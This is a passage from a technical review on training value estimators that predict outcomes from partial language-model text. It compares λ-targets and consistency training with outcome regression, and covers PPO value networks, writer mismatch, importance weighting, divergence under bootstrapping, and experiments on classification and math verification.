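A λ-target relies on predictions further ahead, which shortens the chain. Suppose every unfinished prefix again misses its expected target by the same amount $f$, and the finished texts are right. With $m$ tokens left to write, the error is then

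$$e = f\,\big[1 + (1-\lambda)(m-1)\big].$$

For the 500-token response and $f = 0.0005$, the formula gives 0.25 at λ = 0, about 0.013 at λ = 0.95, about 0.003 at λ = 0.99, and 0.0005 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, the predictions in a target lie about 20 tokens ahead on average, so roughly 25 links, instead of 500, connect the prompt to the label. The formula keeps $f$ constant, but with limited data the noisier targets at high λ may increase it.

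The number of links also determines how fast a network learns. With one-step targets, label information moved back through the tree's lookup table one token per round, so the table entry for the prompt of a 500-token response would stay at its starting value until the 500th refresh of the targets. If the targets come from a frozen copy of the network that receives new weights every 1,000 updates, 500 refreshes take 500,000 updates.

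At λ = 0.95, each refresh carries corrections farther back toward the prompt. If the predictions for all unfinished prefixes start with the same error, about half of the error in the prediction at the prompt is gone after 25 refreshes and nearly all of it after 40.

A neural network can pass information about outcomes back to early prefixes even faster, because it uses the same weights for every prefix. Suppose it learns from the ends of failed solutions that a line contradicting an earlier one is a bad sign. The same update lowers its predictions for other prefixes that contain a contradiction, including some with hundreds of tokens still to come, so the information doesn't have to move back one token at a time. Errors can spread through the shared weights just as quickly.

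### When the network cannot represent the true values

So far the fitting errors could have come from unfinished training. A network may also be unable to represent $V$ at all, and then even unlimited data and perfect optimisation leave an error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, bound that error for linear estimators, whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Their setting is a random process that runs forever and discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. If $\hat V_\lambda$ is the estimator that training with a given λ converges to, then

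$$\|\hat V_\lambda - V\| \;\le\; \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\|\hat V_{\text{best}} - V\|.$$

The bars denote a root-mean-square error in which each state counts as often as the process visits it. $\hat V_{\text{best}}$ is the closest that any weighted sum of the features can come to the true values, so the last term measures the limits of the features themselves. The fraction is how much worse than that the trained estimator can be. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter factor, $(1-\lambda\gamma)/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma-2\lambda\gamma)}$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the two factors are:

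| λ | Original factor | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 5.95 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the features can represent $V$ exactly, the last term is zero and every λ gives the right answer. Otherwise, only λ = 1 guarantees the best available fit. For any fixed λ below 1, both factors grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the undiscounted case of prefix values, so the bound is not useful for text. Responses eventually end, which limits how much error accumulates, as discounting otherwise would, but this case needs a separate analysis.

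The reason for the advantage at λ = 1 applies to any kind of estimator. Regression on outcomes minimises the squared distance to $V$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the predictions, so its best solution is the closest one to $V$ that the network can represent. Consistency training fits targets that contain the network's own errors, so it settles on the predictions that best fit those targets, which need not be the closest to $V$.

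The two-token tree shows the difference. Suppose an estimator cannot distinguish the bare prompt from the prefix B, and has to give both the same prediction $w$. It can predict everything else correctly. Every response passes through the prompt and 30 percent pass through B, so regression chooses the weighted average of the true values, $(0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.6)/1.3 \approx 0.33$. With consistency training, the prompt's target is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3w$, which includes the estimator's own prediction for B. At $w = 0.33$ this target is only 0.17, well below the true 0.25, because the estimator is too pessimistic about B. That pulls $w$ down until

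$$w = \frac{(0.07 + 0.3w) + 0.3 \times 0.6}{1.3}, \quad\text{so}\quad w = 0.25.$$

The prompt's value happens to be exactly right, but the prediction for B is now 0.25 instead of 0.6. Weighted by how often each prefix occurs, the squared error is about 30 percent larger than with regression.

Real value networks run into this limit when judging a prefix requires solving the problem. In one task in *Le Critique*, a language model fills in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time, and the value network has to judge whether the partly filled grid still fits a complete solution. Giving the value network the solved grid improved its outcome predictions more in Sudoku than in the other tasks. A proper Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so in principle the network could have computed the solved grid from the puzzle, but it evidently hadn't, even though it was trained on full outcomes.

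With a finite amount of data, a λ below 1 may still be better. The bound concerns the limit of training, and Cheikhi and Russo note that intuition and experiments suggest temporal-difference learning often reaches its less accurate limit faster. In a shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explain why one might use a λ below 1 despite the bound. They cite experiments, going back to 1988, in which it often sped up convergence, and add that nobody yet fully understood how λ affects speed. Their guarantee covers only linear estimators. They constructed a nonlinear estimator for which temporal-difference training diverges, though they call it contrived and leave open whether this can happen with neural networks.

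### A small residual with a large error

When the current network supplies the targets, the fitting error $f(s)$ is the Bellman residual, which can be estimated during training. By the recursion, this residual is the difference between the error at a prefix and the expected error at its extensions. Any error they share cancels, so the residual can be small even when the network's estimates are inaccurate.

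Two estimators make different kinds of error on the 500-token response. The first drifts, as before, with every prediction 0.0005 above its target. The second has no drift, but its prediction at each unfinished prefix is randomly 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low.

| Estimator | Average size of residual | Error at the prompt | Average error over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
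| Jittery | about 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The drifting estimator's residual is 40 times smaller than the other estimator's, but its error at the prompt is more than 12 times larger, so choosing between them by residual would select the one that is less accurate at the prompt.

Fujimoto and colleagues show that with a discount of 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman residual of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. A small enough residual guarantees accuracy, since the error at a prefix can't exceed the expected sum of the absolute residuals after it. But to guarantee an error below 0.01 at the start of a 500-token response, the average absolute residual would have to be below 0.00002.

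They also trained value functions in standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks, each on a million steps collected by the policy being evaluated. One method minimised the Bellman residual directly, letting training change both sides of the equation. Another used bootstrapped targets from a frozen copy of the network, and a third used Monte Carlo outcomes. Direct minimisation had the lowest residuals and Monte Carlo the highest, but the value errors did not follow that order. Direct minimisation had a higher average value error than the frozen-target method. These experiments are stronger evidence against using the residual to measure accuracy, and against minimising it directly, than against bootstrapping with frozen targets.

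Missing data is a second reason the residual can be small when the error is large. In the earlier case where every training response in the tree begins with A, no label corrects $\hat V(B)$. If the network has learned the correct 0.1 for A, the full-expectation residual at the prompt is zero when it predicts 0 for B and 0.07 for the prompt, and also when it predicts 1 for B and 0.37 for the prompt. Nothing in the data favours the true value of 0.25 over either. Most prefixes of long texts, like B, appear in no training response.

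A sampled target uses only the recorded extension, which avoids this problem. But if each long prefix occurs in only one training text, a network with a perfect score has memorised the outcomes. To match each finished text to its label and make every sampled difference zero, the network must predict that label at all of the text's long prefixes.

### Value networks trained alongside a language model

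Most of the practical evidence on long texts comes from reinforcement learning, where the language model itself is in training. Researchers call that model the policy. In PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, a value network learns alongside the policy and helps decide which tokens to reinforce. A token gets credit, called its advantage, according to how the rest of the response compares with what the network predicted:

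$$\hat A_t = z_t - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $z_t$ is a λ-target. The value network also trains on λ-targets, and the two uses can have different settings. Lowering λ in the value target changes what the network learns. Lowering it in the advantage changes only how much the policy relies on the network's predictions. Only the first is a test of how to train a prefix value estimator.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, separated the two λ settings after ordinary PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. They first followed common practice, using λ = 0.95 for both purposes and starting the value network from a reward model, which scores finished responses. The policy's answers became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

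They traced this to the reward model, which gave lower scores to earlier, less complete text. Its predictions therefore rose steadily through a response, and each rise counted as credit. The credits added up, so the earliest tokens received the most, and the policy learned to skip the long reasoning. Errors of the same sign accumulated here as in the 500-token example, in a network that had not yet learned to predict its target.

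Their remedy had two parts. They trained the value network on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning began, and they set λ to 1 in its targets throughout. They then varied λ in the advantage. These are the scores from their shorter runs, as the percentage of AIME problems solved in a single attempt:

| Value network | λ in value target | λ in advantage | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
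| Started from reward model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| Trained beforehand | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Trained beforehand | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Trained beforehand | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| Trained beforehand | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The first row differs from the others in two ways, so the table cannot separate the effects of the value target and the early training. Yuan and colleagues also report a run without separate settings for λ, which scored 29.4. This run appears to have used λ = 1 for both the value targets and the advantages, because that score and two of its three others are identical to those in the last row of the table. If so, its 12.5-point deficit shows that the policy did worse with noisy advantages but is not evidence about bootstrapped value targets.

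*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, gives stronger evidence. It kept λ = 1 in the value target and set the policy's λ to $1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The full system scored 60 on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. The score fell to 45 without the length adjustment and to 11 without the early training of the value network.

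Without separate settings for λ, the score was 33. *VAPO* attributes this drop to reward signals that decay exponentially as they pass back through a long response. This explanation implies that the value target used a λ below 1 in that run, but the paper doesn't give the number, and the policy's λ may have changed too. The drop fits the argument against bootstrapping over long texts, but it was measured in the policy's test score, and nobody compared the two value networks' predictions with the true chances of success.

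The decay does harm only when the predictions between an early target and the label are wrong or out of date, because accurate predictions also carry information about the outcome back to the early target.

Wang and colleagues ran PPO with λ = 1 for both purposes, and it did not collapse. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 23.1 to 37.5 percent, and their version of VAPO, trained on the same data, reached 37.6 percent. With the 4-billion-parameter model, PPO reached 34.6 percent and VAPO 32.0 percent. Much of VAPO's original advantage over PPO may therefore have come from correcting a poor default, though these models were smaller and their training responses were limited to 8,192 tokens.

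#### Settings just below 1

*Le Critique* uses λ = 1 in both places for its main experiments. In a side experiment on a collection of short reasoning puzzles, it lowered λ in the advantage to 0.999888, chosen so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would still receive about 40 percent of the final outcome's signal. This change clearly improved the policy's reward, averaged over two runs. *Le Critique* points out that earlier comparisons typically tested λ = 1 against a value like 0.95, which removes nearly all of the direct signal at these lengths, so they could not have detected a benefit from a λ this close to 1.

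The experiment kept the value target at λ = 1, so it does not show whether slight bootstrapping makes a value network more accurate. Based on the error formula from earlier, it could be worth trying. The table below applies that formula to the start of an 8,192-token response. The noise calculation assumes that later predictions are exact and that every token contributes equally to the label's variance.

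| λ in value target | Error, as a multiple of the fitting error | Noise variance, as a share of the label's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 411 | 0.1% |
| 0.999888 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

At 0.999888, the accumulated error would be less than twice the fitting error, and more than half of the noise would be gone. Going down to 0.95 would remove almost all the remaining noise but multiply the accumulated error by more than 200.

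#### Full outcomes are not enough

A value network trained without bootstrapping can still be poor. Wang and colleagues tested whether the predictions of PPO's value network, trained without bootstrapping (λ = 1), rose and fell as a response got better or worse. At five points during training, they took eight responses to each of 64 prompts and cut each response off at nine places, from 10 to 90 percent of its length. They estimated the value at each place by sampling up to 128 continuations, then checked whether the network's prediction moved in the same direction as the estimate from one place to the next.

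The network got the direction of change right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last, no better than a coin flip. At the false claim "The only solution is x=0", where the chance of success collapses, the network predicted a rise of 0.036. Some disagreement with the sampled estimates is unavoidable, because they can get the direction of a small change wrong. But in a related test with a fixed policy, excluding changes smaller than one standard error still left accuracy near 51 percent.

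The paper's own design, TPPO, has the network output a change in log-odds at each token and sums these changes to get the prediction. It still learns from full outcomes. After the first checkpoint, it was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points better at predicting the direction of change, and the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score rose from 37.5 to 45.9. TPPO also beat PPO with λ set to 1, 0.95 and 0 in the advantage. The value target used λ = 1 in all of these runs, so the gains come from how the network builds its predictions, not from bootstrapping.

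### Fixed values and moving ones

These results may not apply to a prefix value estimator for a frozen base model, because in reinforcement learning every policy update changes the true values. A value network's predictions for late prefixes may describe an older policy, and a bootstrapped target passes this outdated information back to earlier prefixes. Fresh outcomes, by contrast, come from a recent policy. *Le Critique* notes that a value network can temporarily fall behind as the policy shifts.

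When the base model is frozen, old predictions can be inaccurate but do not go out of date. Slow propagation also matters less, because training can continue until the early predictions have caught up. And a bad value estimate cannot start the feedback loop that Yuan and colleagues saw, in which it changed the policy's behaviour and shortened its responses. Bootstrapping is therefore probably less harmful for a fixed model than ordinary PPO's very low scores suggest.

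Small errors in bootstrapped targets add up over a long response when they have the same sign, even if the policy is fixed. If the network cannot represent the true values, the guaranteed bound on its error at convergence is also looser with λ below 1 than with λ = 1. Freezing the base model removes the error caused by a changing policy and gives the network more time to reduce the other errors.

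Two of these studies include a stage with a fixed policy. Yuan and colleagues trained their value network on a fixed policy before reinforcement learning, which is almost exactly the task of training a prefix value estimator. They used λ = 1 and considered the optimisation more stable as a result, but did not try a lower value at that stage. Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed to compare network designs. The standard network predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5 percent of the time with squared error and 50.7 percent with cross-entropy, compared with 52.7 percent for the cumulative design. A changing policy therefore does not fully explain the standard network's near-chance performance, and bootstrapping did not cause it, since all three networks learned from full outcomes.

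In the closest direct comparison, by Chen and colleagues on a fixed collection of mathematical solutions, λ = 0.95 did slightly worse than λ = 1. The difference is small compared with the 27-point gap in VAPO's test scores, and the model was much smaller. The comparison also didn't include values of λ much closer to 1, which, by the arithmetic above, could remove much of the noise for a long response while adding little accumulated error.

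## Learning from text the base model did not write

People and other language models have already written a great deal of text that a test could label, and using it would avoid having to sample new responses. But a prefix's value depends on how the base model would continue it, and the continuations in this text came from other sources.

Suppose a solution to a math problem is complete except for the last digit of the answer. A careful writer gets that digit right 95 percent of the time, and the base model 60 percent. When they get it wrong, both write the same wrong digit. If all the training texts come from the careful writer, the value learned for this prefix depends on the training target.

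| Training target | Calculation | Value learned |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome | 95 of every 100 texts pass | 0.95 |
| Sampled next prefix | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 | 0.95 |
| Full expectation | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.60 |

Regression learns the writer's acceptance rate, and more data only brings the estimate closer to 0.95. Bootstrapping with sampled targets or λ-targets doesn't help, because the writer also chose the next token.

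The full-expectation target weights each possible next token by the base model's probability, so it does not depend on how often the writer would choose that token. A finished text has the same label whoever wrote it. One token earlier, the target averages these labels using the base model's probabilities, which gives the prefix's value under the base model. The same reasoning applies to each earlier prefix, back to the prompt. The writer affects only which prefixes occur in the training data.

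Mudgal and colleagues present this as an advantage of CD-Q, which can train on an existing collection of scored responses as long as the base model can supply its probabilities. In their summary of training losses, Zhao and colleagues also allow regression to use prefixes from any source, as long as the base model writes the rest. Regression can therefore still use a collection of human solutions if the base model finishes them from various points.

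Combining the two methods in one loss gives a compromise between their estimates. In Meng and colleagues' loss, the labels would pull the example's prediction toward 0.95 and the consistency penalty toward 0.6. The two terms agree in the limit only if the base model wrote the text.

Sampled targets are correct when we want to predict the writer's own endings. Maystre and colleagues define temporal consistency using the next-token distribution of the data. That is the right distribution for predicting the sentiment of a film review from its first words, since the person who began the review also finishes it.

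### Scorers that aren't told who is writing

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of existing process reward models with how often language models succeeded when finishing the partial solutions. The predictions tended to be too optimistic, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. Park and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which language model finishes the solution and how it is sampled, and the reward models receive neither as input. Writer mismatch probably isn't the only cause, since the hardest problems also differed from those the reward models had trained on.

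Such errors matter when a prediction determines how many completions to sample. Park and colleagues calculate that if each completion succeeds with probability $p$, reaching a chance $C$ of at least one success takes $\ln(1-C)/\ln(1-p)$ completions, rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, that is two completions at the careful writer's success probability of 0.95 and six at the base model's 0.6. With only two completions, the base model would succeed at least once just 84 percent of the time.

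Their remedy is to sample completions from the model that will be used and retrain the scorer's output layer on the measured success rates. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) instead gives the value network information about the policy, so that one network can learn from several writers' text without averaging them. How well this works for a new base model depends on how well the network generalises from the writers it was trained on.

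### One ratio or a thousand

Importance weighting corrects for the writer in the way that the earlier weights corrected for an unrepresentative sample. If $b(y \mid s)$ is the writer's probability of the next token, the weight is

$$\rho = \frac{p(y \mid s)}{b(y \mid s)}.$$

In the example, the right digit gets a weight of 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, and the wrong digit gets a weight of 0.4/0.05, or 8. The weighted average of the labels is then 0.6, the correct value.

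A sampled one-step target needs only one such ratio, because it depends on only one of the writer's choices. An outcome label depends on every choice after the prefix, so its weight is the product of all the remaining ratios. Boedecker and Diehl's lecture slides, *MPC and RL*, show the two updates side by side.

The product can become very large or very small. If the base model assigns each of the next 100 tokens a probability 1.1 times the writer's, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If the ratio is 0.9 for each token, the weight is about 0.00003.

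Most texts contain a mixture of ratios above and below 1. Suppose each ratio is independently 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.01 per token. Dividing the number of texts by the average squared weight roughly gives the equivalent number of equally weighted texts. One equally weighted text is equivalent to about 2.7 texts with 100 tokens left, and to about 21,000 with 1,000 tokens left. A one-step target reduces the equivalent number by only about 1 percent.

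Real ratios are not independent. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) compares a model's token probabilities with and without guidance in its context. The variance of the product's logarithm includes the covariances between tokens as well as each token's variance. If the differences tend to go in the same direction across tokens, long products vary even more than the calculation above suggests.

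Importance weights also require the writer's token probabilities, which nobody knows for text written by people. Full-expectation targets need only the base model's.

A target can span several tokens without ratios. At each step, it weights the path through the recorded token by the base model's probability of that token and uses predictions for all the other tokens. The label's weight is then the base model's probability of the entire remaining text. Even if the base model gives each recorded token a probability of 0.8, this weight falls to about 1 percent after 20 tokens, so for long texts the method is again almost pure bootstrapping.

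### Data balanced by outcome

Mismatch can also arise when the base model wrote every text. Suppose 10 percent of its responses pass. If someone balances the training set by keeping all the passing responses and one in nine of the failures, half the remaining texts pass.

At every prefix, this divides the number of failures by nine and leaves the number of successes unchanged. The odds that regression learns are therefore nine times too high, and a true value of $V$ becomes

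$$\frac{9V}{1+8V}.$$

A value of 0.01 becomes 0.083, 0.1 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0.9. The order of the prefixes stays the same, but the ratios between their values change, and guided decoding uses those ratios.

In the two-token tree, where 25 percent of responses pass, balancing the data triples the odds of passing. Regression then learns 0.25 after A and 0.82 after B, instead of the true 0.1 and 0.6. A sampler using these values would start with B 58 percent of the time instead of 72 percent. Sampled consistency targets lead to the same wrong values, because their next-token frequencies come from the balanced data.

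Full-expectation targets still give exactly 0.1, 0.6 and 0.25. Balancing changes how often each response appears, but not the responses' labels or the base model's probabilities, and all four responses remain in the data.

This fails if the finished text doesn't determine the label. Suppose human raters accept a response half the time. After balancing with the factor of nine, 90 percent of its remaining labels are acceptances. The estimator learns 0.9 for the finished text instead of 0.5, and even an exact expectation carries that error back to earlier prefixes.

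Regression is easy to correct when the selection rate is known. Weighting each remaining failure by nine restores the original proportions, and dividing the predicted odds by nine has the same effect. Balancing each prompt separately makes the correction harder because the factor differs between prompts. Regression would learn 0.5 for every bare prompt, however hard the problem, unless someone had recorded the original acceptance rates.

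*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a related error in a model that judges finished answers. The judge's probabilities were calibrated on answers of mixed difficulty, then tested on hard problems, where only 17 percent of answers were correct. Its average predicted chance of being correct was 0.28, but it still ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89 percent of the time. The paper recommends recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. The experiment shows that a change in the mix of outcomes can make probabilities inaccurate while the ranking remains good, but because it used finished answers, it doesn't compare ways of training on prefixes.

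### Values for tokens nobody wrote

The full-expectation target gave 0.6 in the opening example because the careful writer sometimes wrote the wrong digit, and those texts taught the estimator that it leads to failure. If the writer never made this mistake, the target would be

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times \hat V(\text{wrong digit}),$$

and, as in the earlier case where every training response began with A, no label would correct the last term. An estimator that had mostly seen successful texts might guess 0.9 for it, which would make the target 0.96.

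In the extreme case, the collection contains only accepted texts. Every label is then 1, so an estimator that always predicts 1 has no error under either method.

The problem is usually worse with another writer's text than with the base model's own, because people choose tokens that the base model gives low probability more often than the base model samples them. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.2 under the base model, 80 percent of the weight in the target goes to predictions for extensions that the text doesn't contain.

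The missing predictions are not necessarily bad, because other texts may contain the same mistake and the network may recognise it. But *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that a scorer trained on one model's solutions may rank similar solutions reasonably well and still fail to check reasoning steps laid out in a different format. When the base model continues a text differently from the writer, it may also use a different format.

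A direct solution is to have the base model continue the writer's prefixes, then label the completed texts. This supplies the missing examples of failure but brings back some of the work that using existing text avoided.

### How bootstrapping can diverge

An estimator's errors can also grow when it trains on its own predictions. Suppose that after a certain prefix the base model always adds the same token, which ends the response, and the response always fails. The true value is 0 before and after that token. Suppose also that the estimator has one weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for the prefix and $2w$ for the finished text.

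Another writer adds this token in only a fraction $\mu$ of the texts that reach the prefix. The other texts go elsewhere, and different weights predict their values. The full-expectation target for the prefix is still $2w$, because the base model would always add the token. Refitting the estimator to targets computed from the old weight minimises

$$(w_{\text{new}} - 2w_{\text{old}})^2 + \mu\,(2w_{\text{new}} - 0)^2, \quad\text{so}\quad w_{\text{new}} = \frac{2}{1+4\mu}\,w_{\text{old}}.$$

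On the base model's own text, $\mu = 1$ and each refit multiplies the weight by 0.4, so it shrinks toward the correct value of 0. If the writer adds the token only 10 percent of the time, each refit multiplies the weight by about 1.43. An initial weight of 0.1 grows to 0.85 after six refits and keeps growing, because the prefix's target is always twice its prediction and the label that should bring both down appears too rarely.

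This estimator can represent the correct answer, $w = 0$, but not every pair of values. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) showed that bootstrapping can be unstable even with linear estimators. In the usual version of Baird's counterexample, training diverges even though the estimator can represent any set of values.

That example has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The process being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, but all seven states appear equally often in the training data. The predicted value is $2w_i + u$ for each of the first six states and $w_7 + 2u$ for the seventh, where all the states share the weight $u$.

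If the seventh state's prediction starts higher than the others, training on the first six raises their predictions toward it, partly by raising $u$. Every increase in $u$ raises the seventh state's prediction by twice as much, so the target moves further away. Training on the seventh state does little to stop this, because its target is its own prediction multiplied by a discount of 0.99. The weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even when every target is an exact expectation. Training converges if it updates states as often as the evaluated process visits them.

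The combination behind this is function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from another's data), which Boedecker and Diehl call by its standard name, the "deadly triad". Full-expectation targets correct what the estimator learns at each prefix, but not how often it trains on that prefix. A prefix value estimator whose output must lie between 0 and 1 can't diverge to infinity, but the same feedback could push its predictions toward the wrong end of that range.

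The known remedies all have drawbacks:

- Letting training change both sides of the Bellman equation guarantees convergence, as Baird showed, but can be very slow. Baird also proposed mixtures of this method and ordinary bootstrapping that keep the guarantee and can learn faster. As the previous section showed, a small residual can still hide a large error.
- Weighting each prefix by how much more often the base model would reach it restores the right training distribution. The weight is a product of ratios over all the tokens so far, so its variance grows with length.
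- Gradient temporal-difference methods use a second set of weights to follow a true gradient. They converge for linear estimators whoever wrote the data, but add another quantity to learn and tune.
- Freezing the targets and fitting them completely before each refresh solves Baird's example, because that estimator can match any targets. It doesn't solve the one-weight example, where every step was already a complete refit.

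Mudgal and colleagues mention a modification of their procedure, due to Wang and Ueda, that provably converges. Regression on the base model's completions avoids the problem because it doesn't bootstrap.

### What has been measured on language models

A direct test would be to train both kinds of estimator on the base model's text and on another writer's, then compare their predictions with the success rates of base-model completions. Neither Mudgal and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues did this. Mudgal and colleagues say that regression performs best when trained on responses from the base model, but their main experiments don't measure how much worse it performs when trained on other text.

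Both estimators were tested on pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where people had chosen the better response. The consistency-trained estimator agreed with people on 63.1 percent of the test pairs and the regression-trained one on 62.9 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for the reward model that had supplied their training scores. The near-tie is weak evidence about how a mismatch between the text's writer and the base model affects the two methods, because the responses were already finished and neither estimator had to predict how the base model would continue them.

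The evidence from using scorers trained on one model's text to score another's is also indirect. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), scorers trained on a weaker model's solutions brought smaller gains when they selected answers from a stronger one. The paper suggests that the scorers may have learned only the weaker model's behaviour, but the gains could also be smaller because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes to correct.

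## Experiments on predicting the outcome from partial text

Maystre and colleagues compared the two methods on existing documents, where the estimator has to predict the writer's own endings. They trained the same network on them once with λ-targets and once with the label as the target at every prefix (λ = 1), and measured how often each version picked the right category from the first few tokens.

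### Classifying documents after four tokens

The network was OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The documents were medical abstracts (OHSUMED), posts to internet discussion groups (NEWSGROUPS), film reviews (IMDB) and short news articles (AG-NEWS). The network predicts a probability for each category, and the one-step identity holds for each one separately.

The table gives the percentage of correct classifications. The first number in each pair is for direct labels and the second for λ-targets.

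| Documents | Categories | Training texts | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 23 | 11,520 | 30.5 / 33.7 | 65.5 / 68.3 | 81.1 / 81.8 |
| NEWSGROUPS | 20 | 11,314 | 27.7 / 33.4 | 40.1 / 44.7 | 89.0 / 88.5 |
| IMDB | 2 | 25,000 | 63.5 / 64.7 | 74.7 / 75.7 | 94.4 / 94.9 |
| AG-NEWS | 4 | 120,000 | 80.0 / 81.4 | 92.6 / 93.0 | 94.8 / 95.0 |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs. λ-targets did better in all of the twelve comparisons except the one on full newsgroup posts. The gains are largest after four tokens, when most of the text is unread and the label is noisiest as a target. At the finished text, both methods train on the same label, so the small differences there must come from the effect of training at earlier prefixes on the shared weights.

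Noise could also explain the differences between datasets. The two datasets with about 11,000 texts gained 3.2 and 5.7 points after four tokens, while the two larger ones gained 1.2 and 1.4. But four datasets are too few to establish this, since they also differ in subject and number of categories.

Maystre and colleagues chose λ for each dataset from a grid, together with the learning rate and other training settings. The chosen values were 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90, in the order of the table. They tuned regression the same way but without λ, so the λ-target version had one more setting to tune. This might account for a few tenths of a point on full texts, but it is unlikely to explain gains of three to six points after four tokens, because they chose the settings for accuracy on full texts.

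With these values of λ, the label has almost no direct weight in an early target. At the fourth token of a median-length text, that weight is about 0.7 percent on AG-NEWS and below 0.1 percent on the other three datasets. Information about the labels therefore reached the early predictions almost entirely through later ones, yet the early predictions were more accurate than predictions trained directly on the labels. By the formula for accumulated error, a constant fitting error would grow about 14-fold by the start of a typical OHSUMED abstract, so the actual fitting errors were presumably very small or of mixed sign.

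λ-targets may help partly because they allow longer training. On OHSUMED and IMDB, the best λ-target runs made twice as many passes through the data as the best regression runs. Maystre and colleagues also noticed informally that λ-targets reduced overfitting, as Meng and colleagues had found with their consistency penalty.

In a separate test on OHSUMED, the best λ depended on the prefix length but was never 1. Across all four datasets, accuracy on full texts peaked at a λ between 0.8 and 0.98. This range gives targets an average lookahead of about 5 to 50 tokens, so pure one-step bootstrapping was not best either.

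Another baseline used direct labels but trained a separate network for each prefix length. After four tokens, it did worse on all four datasets than the regression-trained network shared across lengths, so training on many lengths usually helps. But on newsgroup posts cut at 16 tokens, the separate network reached 47.3 percent and beat both versions of the shared network.

Maystre and colleagues also compared the methods on OHSUMED using models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Regression needed a network about ten times larger to match the λ-target network. This ratio is based on how well the networks ranked documents by category on one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

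### Grade-school math after eight tokens

In the second experiment, Maystre and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to sample 32 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer and kept one of each per problem. Then they fine-tuned copies of the same model as verifiers, one with λ-targets and one with direct labels.

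After only eight tokens, the λ-target verifier ranked a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one almost 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It clearly outperformed the regression-trained verifier when only a few tokens were available.

Because the training data keeps one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, a problem's difficulty does not predict the label. The verifier had to learn from the solutions themselves, so its success early in a solution probably reflects differences in how correct and incorrect solutions begin. However, this balancing distorts the odds of success, so the verifier's outputs are not prefix values.

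Maystre and colleagues then used the λ-target verifier to save computation. Ordinary best-of-$N$ sampling finishes $N$ solutions and returns the one the verifier scores highest. Their version starts $2N$ solutions, pauses each after ten tokens, finishes only the $N$ most promising, and returns the best of those. For the same accuracy, it generated 23 to 33 percent fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-$N$ or a majority vote.

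Neither of those baselines abandons weak solutions early. A verifier trained by regression would probably also save tokens in the same procedure, but Maystre and colleagues did not report that comparison. The saving is therefore evidence that early predictions are useful, but not that one way of training the verifier is better than the other.

### Two penalties on a reward model

Nikulkov tested both kinds of target on reward models trained on pairs of responses. The standard pairwise loss pushes the final score of the better response above that of the worse one, but it does not train the scores at earlier tokens, and those scores are mostly noise.

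The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two penalties. Write $r(s_t)$ for the score after $t$ tokens and $r(s_T)$ for the score of the finished response. The first penalty is a one-step consistency loss with a sampled target, and the second pulls every earlier score toward the final one:

$$\text{one-step: } \sum_{t<T}\big(r(s_t)-\mathrm{sg}[r(s_{t+1})]\big)^2, \qquad \text{outcome: } \sum_{t<T}\big(r(s_t)-\mathrm{sg}[r(s_T)]\big)^2.$$

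Their weights in the total loss are 0.1 and 0.01.

The outcome penalty resembles per-prefix regression, but its target is the model's own final score, because the pairs show only which response is better and don't provide an observed label. Any error in the final score therefore affects every target in the response. The scores also have no fixed zero point, since adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the pairwise loss nor the penalties. This means a score of 2 does not correspond to any particular chance of acceptance.

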